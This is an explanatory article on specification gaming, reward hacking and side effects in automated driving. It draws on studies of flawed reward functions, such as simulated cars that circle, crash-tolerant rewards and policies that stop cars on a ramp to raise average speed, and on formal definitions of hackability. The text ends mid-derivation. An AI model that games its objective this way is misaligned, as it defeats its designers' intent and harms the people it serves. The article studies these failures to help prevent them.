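# Specification gaming and side effects in automated driving: what happens when narrow objectives meet real roads

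## What do specification gaming and side effects mean for a car that drives itself?

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a human driver. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports driving nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Engineers build or train every such system to maximize or minimize some quantity, called its objective. The objective captures only part of what people want from a driver, which leads to two kinds of failure. In specification gaming, a system does well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. A side effect is a harm that the system causes while pursuing its objective and that the objective does not count. People easily confuse both with distribution shift, where the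 objective may be sound but the road differs from the conditions of training or testing.

### How the car gets from sensors to a path

*Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, lists perception, prediction, planning and control as the four core jobs of a self-driving car's software. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene, including lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts that plan into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes.

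Teams long built separate modules for these jobs, each with its own target. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a perception module can do well on measures of object detection that have little to do with good planning. End-to-end training instead uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust every part of the network. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo, Tesla and the start-up Wayve all train this way now.

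Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company's cars choose a path. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their properties. A slower vision-language model, which processes images and text together, helps with unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes are clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path, which a separate layer of software then checks.

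### Where the planner's objective comes from

A planner has to rank one possible path above another, and engineers have three main ways of giving it a ranking.

The most direct way to specify a car's objective is to write it by hand. A cost function scores each candidate path, with penalties for things like passing close to a cyclist, braking hard or arriving late. The planner generates many candidates and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) cites the Predictive Driver Model as an example and notes that rule-based planners are easy to interpret. But somebody has to think of every penalty and weigh it against the others. Tesla scrapped its older, modular code, and its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained at a conference that "codifying human values was really difficult", Understanding AI reports.

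Imitation learning does away with the list of penalties. Engineers record expert driving, usually by people, and train a policy to copy it. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to pick an action in each situation. The objective is then to match the recording closely. Guan and colleagues find that imitation remains the dominant source of training signal, but they acknowledge its limits. A recorded path shows how one driver handled one situation. Once the policy strays a little from that path, the car enters states that the recordings hardly contain, makes further errors there, and can end up off its route or in a collision.

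In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. A reward function scores each step of behaviour, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour that scores higher. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats reward, cost and loss functions as roughly equivalent, except that designers maximise reward and minimise cost and loss. Guan and colleagues think reinforcement learning is most useful as an addition to imitation, for instance to teach a policy how to recover from its own mistakes. Waymo also uses it, with rewards and penalties for the software's actions in simulation. The company's account does not list these rewards and penalties, so an outsider investigating a real incident will often have to infer the objective from the behaviour.

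Trial and error includes crashes, which is a good reason to do it in a simulator, a program that computes what happens to the car as it moves through a virtual street. Ideally, the simulator also computes what the car's sensors would register and how other road users would respond. Engineers also use simulators for testing. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions, such as a bad lane change, affect what it encounters next. In an open-loop test, engineers only compare the system's plans with a recording, which stays the same whatever the system plans.

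Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. Its engineers can take a recorded drive and simulate what would have happened if the car had kept going instead of yielding. With a generative model, they can also create scenes the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant, or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. These scenes belong to the long tail, the many kinds of situations that are individually rare but common as a group.

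### Purpose, proxy and loophole

Rudner and Toner separate three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want, for example, that the car takes its passenger to the door safely, lawfully and without being a nuisance to others. The design specification is what they put into the system, perhaps points for each metre of progress and penalties for collisions and hard braking. The revealed specification is how the car then behaves on the road. Metres of progress are a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for getting the passenger to the door.

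Leaving something out of the objective can be a reasonable choice. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, part of the manual for the driving simulator highway-env, explains that the developers chose not to reward a safe following distance. They expect a well-trained car to keep one anyway, because the vehicle in front could brake at any time. This works as long as the omitted behavior helps the car's score. Keeping a gap helps the car avoid a collision penalty, but keeping clear of a cycle lane at a drop-off may not improve its score.

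The term "specification gaming" for exploiting such gaps comes largely from the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna. Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, gathered scattered cases into one list and limited the term to clear hacks, excluding solutions that are merely second-rate. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". For example, a car that loses points only for hard stops could earn a perfect score by crawling along at walking pace. When the objective is a reward function, researchers also call this reward hacking.

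The standard example of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent stayed in an isolated lagoon, turning in a large circle and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

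Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance and to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto illustrate the problem with numbers. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If every step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward nets 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the pair nets 1 point. The agent can repeat the pair forever, but it can earn the goal reward only once.

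The usual repair is to make the bonus "potential-based". The designer gives every position a value Φ, and the bonus for moving from position s to position s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) (in the simple case where later rewards count as much as early ones). The agent loses on the return whatever bonus it gained on the way out, so a closed loop yields no net bonus. In the example, a step back would now lose 4 points, and the pair of steps would lose 2, as it did without the bonus. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind attribute the boat's circling to the fact that its targets lacked this property. They also point out that a stronger learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so better training makes a slightly wrong objective riskier.

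### Harm outside the objective, and roads outside the training

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the term "side effects" into this vocabulary. In its example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains any number of other things to break, and an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. Similarly, a robotaxi scored only on dropping passengers at the exact address would lose no points for stopping in a cycle lane and making cyclists swerve into traffic.

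Amodei and colleagues also describe distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. A policy that learned to drive on dry, sunny streets may drive poorly when snow hides the lane markings. A learned system can also be highly confident when it is badly wrong, so a safety check that itself relies on a trained network may fail without warning.

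*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made this division measurable. It uses small worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells, each with two functions. The agent receives the reward R, while a second function, R\*, is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers actually want, including safety. The paper classifies cases where R and R\* differ as specification problems, which include reward gaming and side effects. If the two functions are identical and the agent still does badly, the paper calls this a robustness problem, a category that includes distribution shift.

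In one of the worlds, a miniature boat race, R and R\* differ. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while R\* measures its net movement around the track. Both learning algorithms collected high reward by shuttling back and forth instead of completing the lap. In the "lava world", R and R\* agree. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. After a million training steps, the researchers moved the bridge over the lava by one cell. The two algorithms then averaged −72.5 and −78.5 per attempt, and some agents ran into the lava or bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

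Leike and colleagues suggest that safety research should give priority to specification. An agent that becomes more robust collects more reward, so training already favours robustness, but it creates no pressure to correct a faulty reward function. For driving, this argument holds only in part, because training can push a policy towards coping with snow only if the training includes real or simulated snow.

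### Three questions for any incident

To tell the failures apart in a particular case, it helps to ask:

1. Did the system score well on its objective?
2. Was the harm counted in that objective?
3. Had it been prepared for such conditions?

Specification gaming and side effects can be hard to tell apart because both combine a high score with a bad result. In gaming, the designers meant to score the thing that was lost, but their proxy measured something else. A side effect harms something they left out of the score.

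Suppose a car's designers reward it for every metre it drives towards the destination but forget to subtract the metres it drives away. The car circles the same block all afternoon, because this scores higher than arriving, which would end the trip. The passenger doesn't reach the destination, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. This is specification gaming. The streets are ordinary and familiar from training, so the fault is in the reward, and more training on the same reward would only make the car circle more efficiently.

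In another example, a robotaxi meets a fire engine in a narrow street. Its objective penalizes contact and close passes, so the car stops and stays there, and the fire engine cannot get through. This counts as safe driving under the objective, with perhaps a small penalty for delaying the passenger. The objective doesn't include the minutes lost by people in a burning building. If the car's training included many fire engines in narrow streets, unfamiliarity doesn't explain its behavior, and the blocked road is a side effect.

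The last car comes to an underpass full of still, dark water. Its perception software labels the surface as wet asphalt, and the car drives in and stalls. Judged by its outcome, the drive scores poorly because the objective heavily penalizes damage and stranded passengers, although the planner presumably estimated a very good score beforehand. This is distribution shift, because the training data included no deep standing water. Adding a penalty for flooding would achieve little, since the objective already penalizes the result. Better data or better sensors might help, as might a narrower operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a company allows the system to drive.

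Real incidents often mix the kinds, and the answer to the third question can be a matter of degree. A car that trained on a simulated cul-de-sac with floating furniture has some experience of flooding, but may still misread a flat sheet of water on a fast road at night. A flawed objective can also contribute to an incident in a flood. Perhaps the perception software assigned some uncertainty to the surface, but the planner went ahead because the penalty for lateness outweighed a small estimated risk. Engineers who respond by adding floods to the simulator will address the unfamiliar water but leave the lateness penalty unchanged.

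## Why is good driving so hard to write down as an objective?

In the flood example, the planner's objective penalized lateness too heavily compared with a small risk of stalling. The right penalty is hard to set because someone has to weigh minutes against the chance of a wrecked car, and both against everything else that matters about a drive. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) studied how researchers had handled this in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They devised eight checks for finding faults in a reward function, and most of the published functions failed the first three.

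### Many attributes and many people

Knox and colleagues list eight attributes of a drive that people care about: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside the car. A designer has to find a way to measure each one and combine the measurements into a single number, so that the training algorithm can compare drives.

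Even progress, which looks easy to measure, is hard to reward correctly. Suppose a car's reward is the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi service that drops every passenger halfway would average 0.5, and so would one that cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest, but hardly any passenger would choose the first. The value of a drop-off point also depends on things the car is unlikely to know, such as whether a passenger on the way to a drug store needs urgent medication or a snack.

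The passenger's experience is even harder to specify. A car that brakes later than its passenger would like may be safe but still frighten them, and counting collisions doesn't measure that fear. Designers could ask passengers to rate each ride, but their ratings are biased and people tire of giving them. Knox and colleagues suggest looking at whether passengers book again.

Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in how a car drives. The weight each group deserves may differ between companies and between cities with different driving cultures, so a reward function that suits one city may be wrong for another.

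The attributes come in different units, and researchers usually add them up with weights they find by trial and error. One alternative is to express everything in money, as governments already do for small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Someone would still have to set a dollar value for harms such as frightening a passenger.

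### Rewarding the method instead of the result

Much of a drive's value comes from reaching the destination. If the training algorithm gets a reward only on arrival, it has little information about which of several thousand earlier steering movements helped. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. This is called reward shaping, and the bonus for riding towards the goal in the bicycle experiment was an example.

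Shaping means scoring the designer's own idea of how to achieve an outcome, which goes against the standard textbook advice to score only the outcome itself. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and thought two more arguably did. Some rewards favoured staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight. Others penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

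One highway policy earned half a point for each vehicle it overtook, lost a quarter of a point for each lane change and lost 10 points for a collision. This rewards overtaking, which is not why passengers travel. If each overtake takes one lane change, it nets a quarter of a point, so 40 overtakes offset the penalty for one collision.

This complaint doesn't apply to attributes that people actually care about, such as fuel use. A penalty for burning fuel could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but if the weights are right, giving up a little fuel to avoid a collision raises the total, and the car will do it. Points for staying in the centre of the lane measure nothing that people want for its own sake, so a policy can collect more of them while the drive as a whole gets worse.

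Some kinds of shaping, such as the potential-based bonus described earlier, are safe in the sense that they don't change which policies are best. To use that bonus, designers have to keep the shaping separate from the true reward. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly by corresponding with the researchers, and found that eight used shaping. None of the eight described such a separation or discussed any guarantee that the shaping was safe.

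Only one of them discussed the harm that shaping can do. Its researchers trained a policy for a racing game with the reward v(cos α − d), where v is the car's speed along the lane, α the angle between the car and the lane, and d the distance from the middle of the road. Racing drivers cut across the road in bends to keep up their speed, but this car stayed near the middle, and the researchers acknowledged that it therefore did not follow the best line.

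### A crash or a parked car

People often struggle to score a drive but find it easy to say which of two drives was worse. This allows a simple check of a reward function. If everyone agrees that drive A is worse than drive B, the total reward for A should be lower.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher. The table shows their estimates for three of the seven and for one function that scored the parked car higher. The first three come from work in CARLA, a free simulator of city driving that many researchers use.

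| Task | Staying parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving in CARLA (2018) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout in CARLA (2019) | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

CARLA's original reward gave the car 1 point for each metre of progress. Damage to the car was measured from 0 to 1 and given a weight of 0.00002, so a complete wreck deducted almost nothing, and most of the deduction for the crash came from leaving the lane. The 2018 city-driving task deducted 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, but it also rewarded speed. At 60 km/h the car gained 60 points every tenth of a second, so it could make up the penalty in less than two tenths of a second.

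These results do not mean that the policies learned to crash on purpose, because a completed trip scores about twice as much as a crash in all three failing examples, and a crash also ends the run and any further scoring. If a policy could complete every trip, ranking a crash above not setting off would make no difference. When there is a real chance of crashing, though, setting off scores better on average than staying put, however poor the odds of completing the trip.

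One of the seven functions came from the racing game, where ordinary safety standards hardly apply. The calculation also weights later rewards the same as earlier ones, while nearly all the papers discounted later rewards during training. Discounting would probably not make most of the failing functions pass, since it shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the points the car collected on the way.

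### How many safe trips make up for a crash?

A reward function can put the three outcomes in the right order and still be far too lenient about crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. Write G for the total reward of a drive and p for the probability that a trip succeeds. The indifference point is the value of p that satisfies

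G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful 10 km trip scores +100 and a crash halfway scores −450. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving and parking have the same expected score when 100p − 450(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 450/550, or about 0.82, which means 4.5 successful trips for every crash. The car covers 45 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash, so the break-even rate is one crash per 50 km. A policy that crashes once every 60 km would score better by driving than by staying parked.

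A crash penalty of four and a half times the reward for a whole trip, which the designers might have thought strict, is far too small if they want the break-even point to be one crash per 800,000 km (a target chosen here only for illustration). The car would complete almost 80,000 trips between crashes and earn 100 points on each, so a crash would have to score about −8 million.

The break-even point also depends on the score for staying parked. If the designers take 50 points from a car that doesn't move, the break-even point in the first example falls from 50 km per crash to about 32 km. Penalizing a car for standing still therefore lets it crash more often and still score better than a parked car, even when the crash penalty stays the same.

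The strictest of the nine functions came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It deducted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision, with v in metres per second, or about 2,300 points at the car's average speed. It deducted about 31 points for the time and acceleration of a successful trip, and 120 for sitting still until time ran out. Each successful trip therefore scored about 89 points better than not moving, and 25 of them made up for a crash. The trips were about 40 metres long, so driving scored the same as staying parked at roughly one crash per kilometre. For the intersection task in the table, the two scored the same at one crash per 110 metres.

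For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for the alcohol. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Even under the LeTS-Drive function, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score better than a parked car.

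The comparison is rough because police reports leave out many minor bumps that a simulator would count as collisions, and a task set at one crowded intersection is more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary driving. These differences could explain part of the gap, but it's hard to see how they could explain a factor of 2,000.

### The car that never moves

One objection to a penalty of 8 million points is that it would stop a policy from learning to drive. A policy crashes constantly at the start of training, and with a penalty that large it would soon learn to stay still and get no more practice. On this view, a lenient penalty is sensible early in training, particularly in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody.

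Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that not driving is the correct choice for a policy that is not yet safe enough to drive. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using shaping rigorously. They also argue that a lenient penalty suits only one level of skill, because the penalty that first got the policy moving becomes too weak to make it drive carefully as it improves.

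They propose setting the true crash penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads. Training would start with a small fraction of that penalty and gradually raise it to the full value, so the finished policy would be optimized for the objective the designers chose.

This is a good answer in principle, but they did not test it and leave a practical demonstration to future research. Rare crashes also make learning slow. If the target is one crash per 800,000 km, a policy that is twice as dangerous as it should be still completes about 40,000 trips of 10 km between crashes, so training has to detect the difference from very few events. A company that simulates billions of miles can perhaps manage this, but a university laboratory would find it much harder.

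### What the score leaves out

Knox and colleagues judged that all ten of the reward functions they studied closely lacked at least one of their eight attributes. Researchers most often included time, collisions and progress. A policy trained on progress alone may accelerate and brake harshly, because its score doesn't measure the passenger's comfort. Official statistics are even narrower. Miles per disengagement, the average distance driven before the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over, covers only two of the attributes.

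Knox, Allievi and colleagues admit that this check is subjective. For example, LeTS-Drive penalized acceleration, which arguably covers fuel and part of the passenger's comfort. Their 2021 preprint, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treated a missing attribute as a warning sign, whereas the journal version counts it as a fault. The milder view suits an omission like following distance in highway-env, but the stricter view suits the omission of comfort, because no other part of the score is likely to protect it.

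Designers can also check for loopholes. When a trained policy does something undesirable, they estimate the total reward for that drive and for the same drive with the bad behaviour edited out. If the original drive scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found nothing in the driving papers as blatant as the boat that circled in its lagoon. They suspect that researchers had already removed such failures by tuning the reward. All eight teams that described their design process said they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably.

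That way of working is one of the three warning signs. A team that adjusts a reward until one algorithm behaves well after a certain amount of training has little idea how a stronger algorithm or a longer run would behave under the same reward. Another warning sign is double counting, where a reward function penalizes the same damage twice, for example by including both collisions and repair bills.

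The last warning sign is an incomplete description. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, its discounting, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. These details can change what a reward means. For example, a penalty of 0.1 points per step adds up to 1 point per second if there are ten steps a second, but only 0.05 points per second if each step lasts two seconds.

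### When law and custom disagree

Knox and colleagues think obeying the law may be even harder to score than progress, although the law is already defined. The penalties for breaking it include fines, time lost in court and occasionally prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. A designer would also need a machine-readable version of the traffic laws for every region. And if the reward function subtracts only the expected fine, breaking the law will score well wherever the police rarely check for violations.

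Human drivers also have customs that differ from the written rules, and Tesla had to choose between the two at stop signs. In October 2020 it added a "rolling stop" function to Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. The function let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

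The function worked only if the driver had switched it on, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then recalled 53,822 cars, using a software update to disable the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The recall notice listed the risk as a possible increase in collisions.

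Tesla had designed the function to roll through stop signs. The cars did what the company intended, so this was not specification gaming. The dispute was over what Tesla should have intended, and designers cannot use a reward function to decide that.

Imitation learning does not avoid the choice, because a system that learns from human driving also learns human customs. At a 2023 demonstration of a later version of the system, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that only 0.5 per cent of human drivers come to a full stop at stop signs, according to InsideEVs. A policy that copied those drivers would almost never come to a full stop. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system specially to obey the signs because regulators insisted. Even so, at one intersection during the demonstration, the car slowed but crossed the stop line without stopping.

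In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars for driving that could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs", in the words of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). One of the four problems was how long the cars seemed to wait at stop signs when nobody else was around. Tesla did not specify whether the stops were too short for the law or too long for the drivers behind. Another problem was the cars' speed in some zones, which depended partly on an offset the driver could set, so the driver also influenced how much the speed limit counted. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but issued the recall anyway.

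The same conflict has since appeared in Europe. Swedish investigators were surprised that the system routinely exceeds posted speed limits, according to a Reuters report relayed by newmobility.news (2026). In Belgium, a road-safety group found that it drove too fast in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels and tried to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). Copied human habits could explain the speeding, but so could a driver's setting or a misread sign.

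In *Article 39*, a page on its driving system's approval in Europe, Tesla says that its network learns by imitating safe, high-quality human driving and argues that this is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". That may be a fair description of the technology, but a regulator can't tell from it which human habits Tesla counts as high-quality, or whether they include very common ones like speeding.

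### Has reward design improved?

Most of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined date from 2017 to 2020. The best evidence on later work is *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. Collision penalties, speed control and closeness to the lane centre were among the most common parts of the reward in those papers.

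Their list of reward terms suggests that shaping is still normal practice. Just under 40 of the papers rewarded the car for keeping to the lane centre or a planned path, and about 30 rewarded it for pointing in the right direction. Only seven had a general penalty for breaking traffic rules, such as running a red light, and four penalized jerk, the sudden changes in acceleration that make passengers uncomfortable. Some researchers added more careful measures of danger, including penalties for near misses with pedestrians and for moments when a collision was imminent.

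Delavari and colleagues also found that researchers usually combine several aims into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them, and that they test only a few handcrafted versions of a reward. Most systems had no separate check that a manoeuvre was legal. In about a dozen papers, the simulation ended if the car stayed still for too long, so cars that never move are still a problem.

The review does not apply the eight checks, so it cannot show whether newer reward functions are stricter about crashes than the drunk-teenager standard. It also covers only research in one simulator. Waymo also trains its software with rewards and penalties, but its published account does not give their values, so outsiders cannot work out how many completed trips make up for a crash.

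## How do simulated driving agents exploit a flawed objective?

Knox and colleagues calculated how published reward functions would score a crash or a parked car. To see how a policy responds to a flawed reward, researchers must train one on it and then measure its driving against the real goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with nine deliberately flawed rewards, four of them for traffic. The study is early and its networks are small by current standards, but researchers still use its traffic task to test new methods.

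### A car that stops on the ramp

The experiment used a traffic simulator called Flow. Most of the simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the one in front. A trained policy drives the rest. It receives the position and speed of those cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind each one, and it sets only the acceleration of the cars it controls. In one road layout, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a straight highway.

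The true goal was short commutes without much acceleration, but the proxy used average speed instead of commute time. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reuses the task and lists the proxy's terms as speed, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front), with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward has the same weights and the same other two terms. Faster traffic usually gets people home sooner, so the swap looks harmless.

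Policies with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there. A merging car makes the drivers behind it brake. Those drivers far outnumber the cars on the ramp, so their small losses lower the average speed by more than the merging car's own speed raises it. A car stopped on the ramp contributes a speed of zero and leaves its passengers waiting, but it slows nobody on the highway, so the average is higher.

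Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 2 km to go. The numbers below are invented, and the last two rows show the position after ten minutes.

| | Car merges | Car stays on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the nine highway cars | 80 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Speed of the ramp car | 60 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Average speed (the proxy) | 78 km/h | 81 km/h |
| Trip time of each highway car | 90 s | 80 s |
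| Trip time of the ramp car | 120 s | 600 s so far |
| Average trip time (the true goal) | 93 s | 132 s so far |

Stopping raises the proxy, average speed, by 3 km/h compared with merging, because nine drivers gain 10 km/h each, 90 in total, while the ramp car loses only 60. But it already makes the true goal, average travel time, 39 seconds worse, and every further minute of waiting adds another 6 seconds. With five cars on the highway, the total gain would be only 50 km/h, and merging would score higher. The same reward could therefore pass a test on a quiet road and fail at rush hour.

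### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort flawed proxies into three kinds. A proxy has the wrong weights if it counts the right things in the wrong proportions, such as penalizing acceleration too lightly when the designers want to limit emissions. It has the wrong concept if it uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right quantity in only some of the places or times that matter. For example, a city that monitored speeds only on its highways could push congestion onto local streets.

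An objective can also cover too little of a single planned path. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a score, based on human raters' judgements, that checks a path only at 3 and 5 seconds ahead. A policy trained directly on that score could let the path drift at other times, so the researchers added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds for training.

For each of the nine proxies, Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, with the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the policies on the true reward. Three of the four traffic proxies failed:

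| Flaw in the traffic proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

The other five proxies came from simulations of a pandemic and of blood glucose control, and from an Atari game. Five of the nine proxies led to policies that did worse on the true reward as the networks grew. In four of those five cases, the change was sudden. Past a certain network size, the proxy score rose quickly, the true reward dropped and the policy behaved differently. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Such transitions make testing difficult, because a developer could see a series of small policies merge normally and have no warning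 that the next larger one would block the ramp.

The car learned to stop only with a larger network, even though stopping is a simple manoeuvre. Pan and colleagues treat network size as a rough measure of how many policies the training can search through, but they acknowledge that larger networks are not always more capable, so they also tried other measures. In traffic, they rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed about the same. In the Atari game, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not caused such a decline with that kind of flaw, so the count of five failures in nine depends partly on which kind of capability one increases.

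The count also doesn't estimate how often real reward functions fail, because the researchers built these proxies to be flawed. The simulated roads are simple, too. One is a single merge and the other is a highway that narrows from four lanes to one, with one to four controlled cars among 10 to 20 simulated humans. The policy was meant to manage traffic, so its reward averaged over everyone's speed. A robotaxi rewarded only for its own passenger's progress would have no reason to wait on the ramp. The ramp problem arises only when the reward averages over many people and the policy can raise that average by making one person worse off.

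### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

On the ramp, π merges and π′ stops. Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

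A reward can leave something out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and cares equally about all three. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise that reward while lowering the true one.

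This works because the robot chooses from eight fixed plans, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can also act at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or when either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score.

A coin toss shows why. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and the worst policy, but a third policy gets 60 per cent of the way from worst to best on the proxy and only 40 per cent on the true reward. A policy that tosses a coin before each trip, then follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, averages 50 per cent on both. The proxy ranks the third policy above the coin-toss policy and the true reward ranks it below, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair avoids this only if every policy gets the same percentage on both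 rewards, which makes the two rankings identical. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that cannot remember a coin toss, and to sets that contain only policies close to the best on the proxy.

Practically every reward function for driving is hackable by this definition. But the definition does not account for how likely training is to reach the policies in question, and it includes policies that do badly on the proxy and well on the true goal, which are seldom dangerous. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem is a good reason not to expect a proof that a driving reward is safe to optimize, but it is little help in predicting how often things will go wrong.

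### Why correlation gives so little protection

A proxy that tracks the true goal under human-like driving can still fail when a policy is trained on it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) demonstrated this in the same traffic simulator. When the controlled cars followed a model of human behaviour, higher average speeds clearly went with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on the proxy had a median true reward of −57,380, about 25 times worse than the −2,280 for the human-like driving. A policy trained on the true reward scored −930.

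The correlation between the proxy and the true objective failed because it was an average over the cars' observed behaviour. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so such stops have almost no effect on the correlation, however bad they are for the people waiting. Training on the proxy then makes the policy more likely to produce these stops, because average speed is high when they happen.

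Liu and colleagues derive a bound that shows how weak the protection is. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their average under the original driving. Let r be the correlation between them, P the new policy's gain on the proxy, and χ² a measure of how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the original. Then

true gain ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

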